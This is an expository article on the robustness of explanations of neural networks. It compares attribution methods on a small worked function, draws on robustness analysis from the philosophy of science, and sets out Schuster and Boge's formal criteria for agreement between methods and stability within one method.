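# Robustness of AI explanations: agreement between methods and stability under perturbation

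## How explanation methods account for a neural network's prediction

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to show what produced a model's output, such as which words led a filter to flag a message or which pixels led a classifier to report a tumour. An explanation's robustness is the degree to which it stays the same when someone changes how they obtain it, for example by using another method or slightly altering the input. Researchers care about robustness mainly because they rarely have a better way to check an explanation.

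### What a network computes

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the entries in a patient's record, and returns other numbers. A classifier returns one score for each possible label. The network computes its outputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant called its bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

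Someone with all of a neural network's parameters can repeat every step of its calculation and still not know why it classified a particular photograph as "fireboat". In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) collect two reasons from the philosophical literature. The first is that no human can hold so many parameters in mind and reconstruct the inference from them. The second, which applies even to a small network, is that a weight is an adjustable number with no content of its own, unlike the constant in a physical model that stands for a mass or a charge. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise a further difficulty in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which is that different parameters can compute the same function. If the bias and all the weights going into a ReLU unit are doubled and the weights coming out of it are halved, every output of the network stays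 the same. Training may end at either setting, so the size of a single weight is weak evidence about what the network does.

An explanation method takes a trained model, and usually one input, and returns an account of what produced the prediction. Some methods return rules or comparable examples, but the most widely used kind returns an attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for its contribution to one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Measuring a feature's contribution means comparing the case with one where the feature is missing, so most methods need a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". For images, the baseline is often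 a black picture.

### The standard methods on one small function

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂ outputs 7.5 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). It is far simpler than any network, but credit for its output is still hard to divide between the inputs because the effect of x₁ depends on the value of x₂.

The gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, takes the least computation of these methods. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) and called the result a saliency map. For the small function, ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂ = 3 and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁ + 0.5 = 2.5, so the attribution is (3, 2.5). These numbers are slopes, not shares of the 7.5. Slopes can also mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example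 of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although the output depends only on x.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its feature, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, much as one reads a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value. Here it gives (6, 7.5). These values add up to 13.5, nearly twice the output, because the method counts the full value of the term x₁x₂ once for each feature.

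Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. On the small function, the line runs through the points (2α, 3α). The first feature gets 2 · ∫ 3α dα = 3, and the second gets 3 · ∫ (2α + 0.5) dα = 4.5. The sum is 7.5, which equals the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Integrated gradients has this property, called completeness, in general, so in the flat-function case it gives x its full credit of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only their method satisfies a short list of such requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the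 Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacements.

Occlusion needs no derivatives. One sets a feature to its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

Occlusionᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering parts of an image and watching the classifier's output. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the small function from 7.5 to 1.5, and setting x₂ to zero instead lowers it to 0, so occlusion gives (6, 7.5). This matches gradient times input because the function is a straight line in each feature taken alone. For real networks, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the result depends strongly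 on how many features one removes at a time.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Start from the baseline, switch the features on one by one in some order, and note how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and d is the number of features, then

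φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over all sets S without i.

With two features there are two orders. If x₁ goes first, it adds nothing and x₂ then adds 7.5. If x₂ goes first, it adds 1.5 and x₁ then adds 6. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ an attribution of 3 and x₂ an attribution of 4.5. An exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations of v, so beyond about twenty features programs have to sample or exploit the model's structure. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this idea to machine learning at large under the name SHAP. They define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known values of the features in S. They proved that, once v is fixed, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never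 falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a simple stand-in for the model around one input. It switches random subsets of features off, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a simple model g, usually a linear one with few terms, to the results. Inputs close to the original weigh more. Formally it minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

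where z is an altered input, z′ the matching list of ones and zeros for features left on or off, π(z) the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the attribution. For the small function there are only four on–off combinations, with outputs 0, 0, 1.5 and 7.5. A linear fit that weighs them equally gives (3, 4.5). If the weight halves with each feature switched off, the same fit gives (4, 5.5).

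Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to produce grids of activations, called feature maps, that roughly preserve position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to each map Aₖ in the last convolutional layer. Each map's weight is the average of this gradient over its Z positions, αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j). The explanation is the weighted sum of the maps with negative values set to zero, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). In the networks they used, this is a coarse 14 by 14 grid, which they stretch over the image as a heatmap. Grad-CAM cannot be applied to the small function, which has no convolutional layer.

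| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | x₁ |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 7.5 | 13.5 | x₂ |
| Occlusion | 6 | 7.5 | 13.5 | x₂ |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | x₂ |
| Shapley values | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | x₂ |
| LIME, equal weights | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | x₂ |
| LIME, halving weights | 4 | 5.5 | 9.5 | x₂ |

Every row is arithmetically correct, and the rows differ because the methods define "contribution" differently. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, where at (1, 3) integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁ and Shapley values split it evenly. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The attributions from a single method can also depend on the baseline. Changing it from (0, 0) to (2,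 0), where the output is also 0, changes the integrated gradients result from (3, 4.5) to (0, 7.5). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar product and conclude that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

### Local and global, model and world

All these attributions are local explanations, which means they concern one prediction. At the input (3, 2), the gradient of the same small function is (2, 3.5), and the ranking of the two features reverses. A global explanation concerns the whole model. A common way to produce one is to combine many local attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues instead pick a small set of representative cases for a person to review. They also warn that a feature can matter a lot near one input but little in the model overall, or the reverse.

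Explanations also differ in whether they are about the model or about the world. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier (a support vector machine, not a neural network) to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of unseen messages correctly, but LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". This explanation is informative about the model, and the data support it, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. But it is useless for understanding how atheists and Christians write. Some users want to learn about the world, and care about the model only as a reliable detector of patterns that humans have missed. An attribution may help them too, but only if it is right about how the model uses the pattern and the pattern also holds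 in the world.

### The missing answer key

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does. For a real network, the correct explanation is usually unknown, except where researchers have built in a known answer. Training produced the decision rule, so no designer wrote it down. A full trace of the calculation is available, but the explanation was supposed to condense that trace. The small function suggests that missing information is not the only problem, because its whole formula is known and still does not determine how to divide the credit for x₁x₂.

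Indirect tests also have problems. One test is to delete the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the score drops, but it may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Another is to measure how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but a network may well use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of separated the faults of the altered data, the model and the attribution method, so they turned to formal requirements such as completeness. Those requirements exclude some methods but don't identify a single best one. For example, (3, 4.5) and (0, 7.5) both satisfy completeness because each adds up to 7.5.

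Judging an explanation by its plausibility, meaning its agreement with what a human would expect, can be misleading. The list with "Posting" and "Host" looked absurd but exposed a real fault, which a more plausible list of theological terms would have hidden. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about images, where a heatmap can match the human annotation perfectly while the model relies on something outside the annotated area.

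### What an output needs before it explains anything

Even a faithful heatmap needs to be interpreted. Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that the output of an XAI method helps to explain a real-world phenomenon only once researchers combine it with background knowledge to form a hypothesis, and that this hypothesis must make predictions that could fail.

Boge and Mosig discuss a case from pharmacology. Feldmann and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish compounds that act on two biological targets from compounds that act on one, and used Shapley values to mark the atoms that mattered most to the predictions. A chemist could see that the marked atoms in several compounds formed caffeine, which suggested the hypothesis that a caffeine substructure causes a certain class of compounds to act on two targets. A literature search then found an earlier study of a separate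 group of caffeine derivatives that did act on two targets. This supports the hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than a new experiment on compounds with and without caffeine would provide, which Boge and Mosig suggest as a next step.

Their other main case is a network that Schuhmacher and colleagues trained to recognise images of tumorous tissue. Its activation maps highlighted particular regions, which might have been tumour or merely bright pixels. The researchers stained the tissue to find out, and the results were consistent with tumour. The stain identifies the tissue, but the activation map is still the only evidence that the network relied on those regions for its prediction.

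## Robustness analysis in the philosophy of science

Scientists outside machine learning have long had to judge results without a known correct answer to check them against. An ecologist cannot look up the correct equation for a food web, and physicists in 1900 could not see a molecule. Scientists can instead use robustness analysis, which means trying to get the same result by other means. If they succeed, the result is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Philosophers who studied the practice also described how it fails, and explanations of neural networks can fail in the same ways.

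### Levins's independent lies

Population biologists write equations for how species grow, compete and evolve. Every usable equation simplifies, so a result may come from a false simplification rather than the biology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models led to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", where the lies are the models' simplifications.

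His main example is the claim that an uncertain environment leads a species to evolve a broad niche, one that spans a wide range of conditions, often because the population contains several distinct types. His first model has two habitats, and fitness falls in the same way for every type of organism as conditions move away from that type's ideal. Suppose habitat 1 makes up 60% of the environment, and each specialist has fitness 1 in its own habitat and 0.2 in the other. A population split evenly between the two specialists then averages 0.6 in both habitats. If the habitats lie side by side and each individual meets both, fitnesses add up, and the habitat 1 specialist has an overall fitness of 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.68, higher than the mixture's 0.6. If the whole environment switches between generations, fitnesses multiply, and the same specialist's fitness is 1^0.6 · 0.2^0.4 ≈ 0.53, lower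 than the mixture's.

Levins's second model allows a continuous range of environments and fixes only the total fitness C that a population can spread over them. When conditions vary over time, the best allocation is W(s) = C · P(s), where P(s) is how often environment s occurs, so a more variable environment gives a broader niche. The first two models ignore genetics and assume evolution moves towards the optimum. The third model therefore follows selection on one gene with two variants, and sufficient uncertainty again broadens the niche.

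Levins also gave an example of a result that is not robust. In the logistic equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

x is the population size, r its rate of increase and K the size that the environment can support. The equation can be used to derive the claim that a higher r leads to a smaller average population. Another biologist, Egbert Leigh, had derived the same claim from a system of predators and prey that has no K. Levins still rejected it. In both models a high r speeds up a population's crash from above as well as its growth from below, and nobody had intended r to mean that. A term −px for outside predation can reverse the result. With K constant, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. The two models agreed because of a shared error, a mistake that several methods make together because they rest on the same assumption.

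### Wimsatt on independent means of detection

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea from models to measurement, experiment and everyday perception. We trust that a table is real partly because sight and touch find its edges in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses consistently. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, described robustness analysis as four tasks:

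1. Examine several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for what stays the same across their results.
3. Find out how far this invariance extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain the cases where it breaks down.

Wimsatt used simple probability to justify the emphasis on independence. If an argument has m steps and each has an independent chance p₀ of error, the argument succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)ᵐ. With ten steps and a 10% chance of error at each, the probability of success is 35%. But if m separate arguments reach the same conclusion, and each has an independent chance p₀ of failing, they all fail with probability p₀ᵐ. For three arguments at 10%, that probability is one in a thousand. If the three arguments share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the probability that they all fail rises to about one in ten.

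Wimsatt's case study is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of it, almost all of which predicted that it would rarely matter. Yet in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade traced the conflict to five unrealistic assumptions, each of which worked against group selection on its own. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how fast they reproduce, which leaves out the stronger source of selection. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection and others sceptical, so a shared prejudice cannot explain the pattern. Wimsatt blamed the habit of treating a group as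 just a collection of individuals. The fact that methods come from different authors is therefore weak evidence that the methods are independent.

The opposite mistake is to discard something real because it varies. Wimsatt describes how engineers sharpened satellite pictures of Mars by combining many images, which averaged out random noise. The procedure also erased the moon Deimos, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew that Deimos was there and could adjust the program to restore it.

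### Brownian motion

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen granules jittering in water. Einstein later attributed the motion to collisions with water molecules, and Jean Perrin's experiments in the early twentieth century persuaded many physicists that he was right. Perrin counted the motion's persistence across different particles, liquids and conditions as evidence for this explanation. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) lists some rival explanations, including currents, evaporation and a sexual drive in the pollen. Perrin could draw on decades of earlier tests as well as his own, and each test below counts against a particular rival.

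| What the experimenters did | Rival explanation it removed |
|---|---|
| Used inorganic particles instead of pollen | A drive or life force in the pollen |
| Enclosed tiny drops of water in oil | Evaporation |
| Watched two neighbouring particles, which moved independently | Currents, which would carry both along |
| Compared a busy street with the quiet countryside | Vibrations of the ground |
| Dimmed the light or changed its colour | Disturbance by the lamp |

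Repeating the experiment with pollen from a hundred more plants would have added a hundred agreeing results without ruling out any of these rival explanations. The choice of variations therefore matters more than their number, an idea that Schupbach (2018) later put into probabilistic terms.

Perrin's measurements also agreed quantitatively. He measured how tiny grains of resin thin out with height in a liquid and how far they wander in a given time. He calculated Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, from each measurement and got values between about 6 and 7 × 10²³. Different measurements are less likely to agree by chance on a number than on the presence of motion.

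### Measurements, models and procedures

Each of these tests involved real particles in a real liquid, so moving molecules could have caused every result. Agreement among idealised models is different. As Harris points out, the models' results hold in "model land", and a fact about nature cannot by itself explain why an equation yields a certain answer. Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that agreement among models can still confirm a hypothesis just as agreement among experiments can.

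Explanation methods resemble both experiments and idealised models. Occlusion and LIME run the actual network on altered inputs, much as an experimenter intervenes on a real system. But they also idealise. LIME approximates the network with a simple model, and occlusion replaces part of the input with a baseline. Two methods that use the same baseline may therefore agree because of the baseline.

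Agreement among measurements can fail in a similar way, because each measurement relies on assumptions about the apparatus and the background. Staley (2004), who studied the discovery of the top quark at Fermilab, distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security, meaning how well the claim survives if an assumption behind it turns out to be false. The physicists searched for the quark's decay products in several ways. One search counted collisions that produced two electrons or muons, and others looked for signs of a bottom quark. Each needed an estimate of how many such events ordinary processes would produce. If one estimate was wrong, another search could still support the claim, and one search could also help check an assumption behind another. Both benefits shrink if the searches use the same estimate.

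All these cases concern result robustness, which means that different procedures yield the same finding. Karaca (2018), in *Two Senses of Experimental Robustness*, adds procedure robustness, the capacity of an experimental procedure to keep performing its intended function when its inputs vary. Comparing LIME with integrated gradients on one photograph tests result robustness, while running LIME on slightly altered copies of the photograph tests procedure robustness. A method can pass the second test and still be wrong every time if its intended function was badly chosen.

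### When agreement is suspect

A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg for everyone is consistent but useless. Psychologists faced a subtler form of this problem when testing traits such as honesty, which nobody can observe directly. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not agree too much.

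To check both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. They should also correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method and, ideally, more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. A high correlation in that last group suggests the method itself is producing the scores.

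Many published tests did badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Most of the agreement between the ratings came from the rating method, but someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are also honest.

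The classic failure was a test of "social intelligence". Its parts included memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states. These three correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated with three parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so there was no evidence that the test measured anything separate. Campbell and Fiske concluded that a test can be invalidated if it correlates too highly with other tests.

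Wimsatt treats discriminant validity as a safeguard for robustness analysis, since a result may stay the same only because the methods are insensitive to what they are supposed to detect. The counterpart for explanation methods is discrimination, a method's ability to give different explanations when the model or its prediction differs. Stability tests don't measure this ability, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every network and image would pass any of them.

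### Can false models support a true conclusion?

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober attacked Levins's argument in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). They considered a set of models that all imply a result R. If we know that one of the models is true, R must be true. If we know that all of them are false, their agreement does not make R true. If we don't know whether any is true, their agreement still doesn't prove R. Levins had called his own models lies, which puts them in the second case. Orzack and Sober also objected that robustness seemed to offer a kind of confirmation without observation.

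Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a model is usually partly true and partly false. He divided each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a variable part Vᵢ, which differs from model to model. In the niche example, the core includes the idea that fitness depends on how well an organism matches its environment, and the variable parts include the shape of the fitness curve and the number of habitats. If C with V₁ implies R, C with V₂ implies R, and so on, then

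C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) together imply R.

Suppose several models share a core C, differ in their other parts, and all imply a result R. If the variable parts cover every admissible alternative, C alone implies R. If they cover only some, confidence that C implies R grows with the range they cover. Scientists use observation to choose the core and again to test its predictions.

This answers the objection that robustness replaces observation, but it also limits what agreement can show. Agreement supports the conditional "if C, then R", and evidence for C has to come from elsewhere. The group-selection models fit this analysis because their widely shared assumptions acted as part of the core. The models showed fairly reliably what follows from those assumptions, and the mistake was to believe the conclusion without checking the assumptions themselves.

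Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, gave a fuller account of how to get from a set of models to a robust theorem. His main example starts from Vito Volterra's equations for prey V and predators P:

dV/dt = rV − aVP  
dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of capture and b the rate at which captured prey become new predators. The populations balance at V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the new balance has more prey and fewer predators.

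Weisberg's procedure begins with a varied group of models that share such a result. For example, the pesticide has the same effect in a model that limits the prey's food supply, as long as the predators survive. The modeller then finds the structure that produces the result in each model, which here is that more prey lead to more predators, and more predators to fewer prey. Next, the modeller interprets that structure as a claim about causes in real populations and states a theorem, together with the conditions under which it breaks down. Here the theorem is that, other things being equal, if predators and prey are coupled in this way, a general pesticide will favour the prey.

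Weisberg holds that such a theorem has some confirmation even before anyone tests it directly. Mathematics establishes the link between structure and result inside the models, and the earlier successful use of similar equations in ecology supports the assumption that they can represent real populations. This reply is only as strong as that record of success, and explanation methods, which have no known correct answers to be checked against, have a weaker record.

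### A definition for machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for several things, including accuracy on images from a new camera and resistance to deliberate tampering. *Beyond Generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives several reasons why classical robustness analysis does not transfer directly to machine learning. The philosophical debate mostly concerns small analytical models that involve no learning, while accounts of robustness in computer simulation are often specific to fields such as climate science. Machine learning also puts predictive success ahead of accurate representation. Its models are opaque, so it is hard to find a structure that several of them share. Developers usually test one model on varied data instead of comparing several models. When they have several, they tend to combine them into an ensemble to improve predictions.

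Some of these reasons are weaker for explanations than for predictions. An explanation is supposed to represent the network accurately, and researchers do compare several explanation methods on one network. Anyone can also inspect the methods and see whether two of them use the same baseline. Opacity remains a problem because it is hard to tell whether that baseline suits a particular network.

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness using four terms. The target is what should stay stable, and the modifier is what someone changes. The domain is the range of changes considered, and the tolerance is how much the target can acceptably change. A target is robust to a modifier if relevant changes to the modifier within the domain never alter the target by more than the tolerance. The definition concerns what would happen under these changes, so nobody has to carry them all out. A target is trivially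 robust to a modifier that has no influence on it.

The choice of domain and tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less variation in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. In the earlier example, a new baseline changed the integrated gradients result from (3, 4.5) to (0, 7.5). Here the attribution is the target, the baseline is the modifier, and the two baselines are the domain. The attribution is robust if the tolerance requires only that x₂ receive a larger value than x₁, but not if each value may change by at most 1.

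## Two criteria for a robust explanation

Freiesleben and Grote's definition applies to any target and any modifier, so it doesn't specify which changes an explanation should be robust to. Schuster and Boge specify them with two criteria. Explanatory robustness (ER) compares the explanations that different methods give. Explanation method robustness (EMR) compares the explanations that one method gives for different cases, where a case is either a single prediction or a whole model. Each criterion has one part that requires the explanations to agree and another that requires them to differ.

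| | Same or similar cases | Different cases |
|---|---|---|
| Different methods | ER-1: explanations match | ER-2: explanations differ |
| One method | EMR-1: explanations are similar | EMR-2: explanations differ |

The right-hand column applies Campbell and Fiske's discriminant validity, a concept from psychological testing, to explanations. Researchers have paid much less attention to this column than to the left-hand one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 sources that propose automatic ways of evaluating explanations. Nineteen of these compare methods with one another, and 19 check whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Only two check whether different inputs get different explanations, and five check whether different labels for the same input get different explanations.

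### Agreement between two methods

For a local explanation, the case is a pair z = (x, y) of an input and the model's output. Let E(z) be the first method's explanation and Ê(z) the second's. (Schuster and Boge write X for an explanation and reuse some letters for tolerances. Here each quantity has its own letter.) ER-1 requires

d(E(z), φ(Ê(z))) < ε  (local ER-1)

where d is a distance between explanations, φ translates the second method's output into the format of the first, and ε is the tolerance. For global explanations the model f takes the place of z:

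d(E(f), φ(Ê(f))) < ε′  (global ER-1)

The two methods must have the same goal. For example, Schuster and Boge say that a global SHAP explanation should not be compared with a local LIME explanation.

The earlier function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂ shows how much depends on these choices. At the input (2, 3), the gradient gave (3, 2.5), occlusion (6, 7.5) and integrated gradients (3, 4.5). Let φ scale each attribution to sum to 1, and let d add up the absolute differences. The scaled attributions are then (0.545, 0.455), (0.444, 0.556) and (0.4, 0.6), respectively.

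| Pair | Distance | Agree at ε = 0.1 | at ε = 0.25 | at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients | 0.291 | no | no | yes |
| Gradient, occlusion | 0.202 | no | yes | yes |
| Occlusion, integrated gradients | 0.089 | yes | yes | yes |

The gradient fails the agreement test at a tolerance of 0.1, but all three methods pass at 0.3, even though the gradient ranks x₁ first while occlusion and integrated gradients rank x₂ first. At 0.25, the gradient agrees with occlusion and occlusion agrees with integrated gradients, but the gradient does not agree with integrated gradients. Anyone testing several methods therefore has to compare every pair.

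The choice of translation can change the result as much as the choice of tolerance. Without scaling, the gradient is 2 away from integrated gradients and occlusion is 6 away, so the gradient is now the closer of the two. If φ first multiplies the gradient by the input, the scaled result is (0.444, 0.556), which passes at a tolerance of 0.1.

### Different explanations for different cases

ER-2 compares one method's explanation of a case with the other method's explanation of a different case, z* or f*:

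if d′(z, z*) > γ, then d(E(z), φ(Ê(z*))) > η  (local ER-2)

if D(f, f*) > γ′, then d(E(f), φ(Ê(f*))) > η′  (global ER-2)

Here d′ measures how different two predictions are, and D measures how different two models are. The tolerances γ and γ′ determine when cases count as different, and η and η′ set how far apart the explanations of different cases must be.

At (3, 2) the gradient of the small function is (2, 3.5), or (0.364, 0.636) after scaling. This is 0.073 away from the integrated gradients result at (2, 3), whereas the gradient at (2, 3) was 0.291 away. The two methods' results are therefore closer across these two inputs than they are at (2, 3). If the inputs are different under d′ and η is 0.1, the methods fail ER-2.

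Schuster and Boge accept that different cases sometimes deserve the same explanation, so they also offer a weaker version:

Pr[d(E(z), φ(Ê(z*))) < Δ | d′(z, z*) > γ] < λ  (local ER-2′)

Pr[d(E(f), φ(Ê(f*))) < Δ′ | D(f, f*) > γ′] < λ′  (global ER-2′)

The first line means that, among pairs of cases more than γ apart, the share with explanations closer than Δ must stay below λ. That share depends on how the evaluator draws the pairs, for example from the test data or from all possible inputs. If someone knows in advance which distant cases should share an explanation, λ can be larger for those pairs.

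### Consistency within one method

EMR applies the same idea to a single method. It needs no φ because all the explanations have the same format.

if d′(z, z*) < α, then d(E(z), E(z*)) < δ  (EMR-1)

if d′(z, z*) > β, then d(E(z), E(z*)) > κ  (EMR-2)

Pr[d(E(z), E(z*)) < Δ | d′(z, z*) > β] < λ  (EMR-2′)

The global versions again compare models:

if D(f, f*) < α′, then d(E(f), E(f*)) < δ′  (global EMR-1)

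if D(f, f*) > β′, then d(E(f), E(f*)) > κ′  (global EMR-2)

Pr[d(E(f), E(f*)) < Δ′ | D(f, f*) > β′] < λ′  (global EMR-2′)

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) sets out three very similar rules that predate these. Identical objects should get identical explanations (identity), non-identical objects should get non-identical ones (separability), and similar objects should get similar ones (stability). Separability is stricter than EMR-2 because it applies to any difference between objects, however small. The paper describes an exception in which two credit card transactions differ only in the weather on the day, and the fraud detector ignores the weather. A correct method should then explain both in the same way. To exclude such cases, the paper assumes that the model has no irrelevant features, which is true of few real models. It also recommends reporting the percentage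 of cases that satisfy each rule, since ten violations in twenty thousand cases hardly discredit a method. EMR-2′ makes a similar allowance through λ.

The identity rule covers randomness in the explanation method, which the EMR formulas leave out. In those formulas, E(z) is a single fixed explanation, but LIME draws random samples and can return two different explanations of the same prediction. An evaluator can include this variation in EMR-1 by running the method twice on one input and treating the runs as two cases at distance zero.

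### Measuring the difference between cases

A suitable d′ is harder to find than it looks. If someone adds the same constant to every pixel of a photograph and the prediction doesn't change, Schuster and Boge would want to treat the two photographs as the same case, but the pixel-by-pixel distance between them isn't zero. Schuster and Boge therefore allow d′ to transform inputs and outputs before comparing them, for example to compare their meaning.

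Schuster and Boge also allow d′ to return two numbers, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. The evaluator then has to decide whether two cases count as different when either number is large or only when both are. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered imperceptibly so that the prediction changes, which means the inputs are close but the outputs are far apart. They want EMR-2 to require a new explanation here, since a method that gave the old one would hide the model's weakness. The two cases therefore have to count as different when either number is large.

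The strict EMR-2 requires different explanations for two very different loan applications, even if the model rejects both for the same reason. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists a possible requirement for counterfactual explanations, which tell a person how an input would have to change for the decision to change. Under this requirement, all inputs with the same decision must get the same explanation. No method can satisfy both requirements for these two applications.

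Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) add a third possibility in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They measure the change in an explanation relative to the change in the input, in the output or in the model's internal representation. The internal measure can distinguish two cases that have similar inputs and outputs but are processed differently by the network, which d′ cannot do because it is computed only from inputs and outputs.

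### Measuring the difference between models

For D, Schuster and Boge suggest comparing output probabilities. Most classifiers end in a softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose that, for one image, model f gives two labels probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and model f* gives them (0.6, 0.4). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), is 0.226 from f to f* and 0.311 from f* to f, so it depends on which model comes first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each model to their average, (0.75, 0.25). It is 0.063 in both directions. Averaging over many images gives a value for the whole model.

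An output-based D cannot distinguish two models that give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose every photograph of a horse in a test set carries a photographer's watermark. A network that recognises horses and one that recognises the watermark may give the same probabilities for the whole set. D is then zero, and global EMR-1 requires similar explanations for two networks that work differently. Schuster and Boge say that D may sometimes have to take the architecture into account, and one of their own examples requires it. They expect saliency maps for a convolutional network and a transformer, a different type of network, to differ. If the two networks give nearly the same outputs, global EMR-1 with an output-based D requires the maps to be similar.

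*Agree to Disagree* (2021) compares variants of one architecture that differ only in their training. For each pair of variants, it averages the distance between their explanations over all inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency is 1 minus the average over all pairs. For example, if three variants have pair distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.2 and consistency is 0.8. Averaging over inputs allows a global test of a method that produces only local explanations.

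### Why EMR comes first

Schuster and Boge recommend first checking that every method satisfies EMR and only then comparing the methods' explanations, because agreement between unreliable methods may be a fluke.

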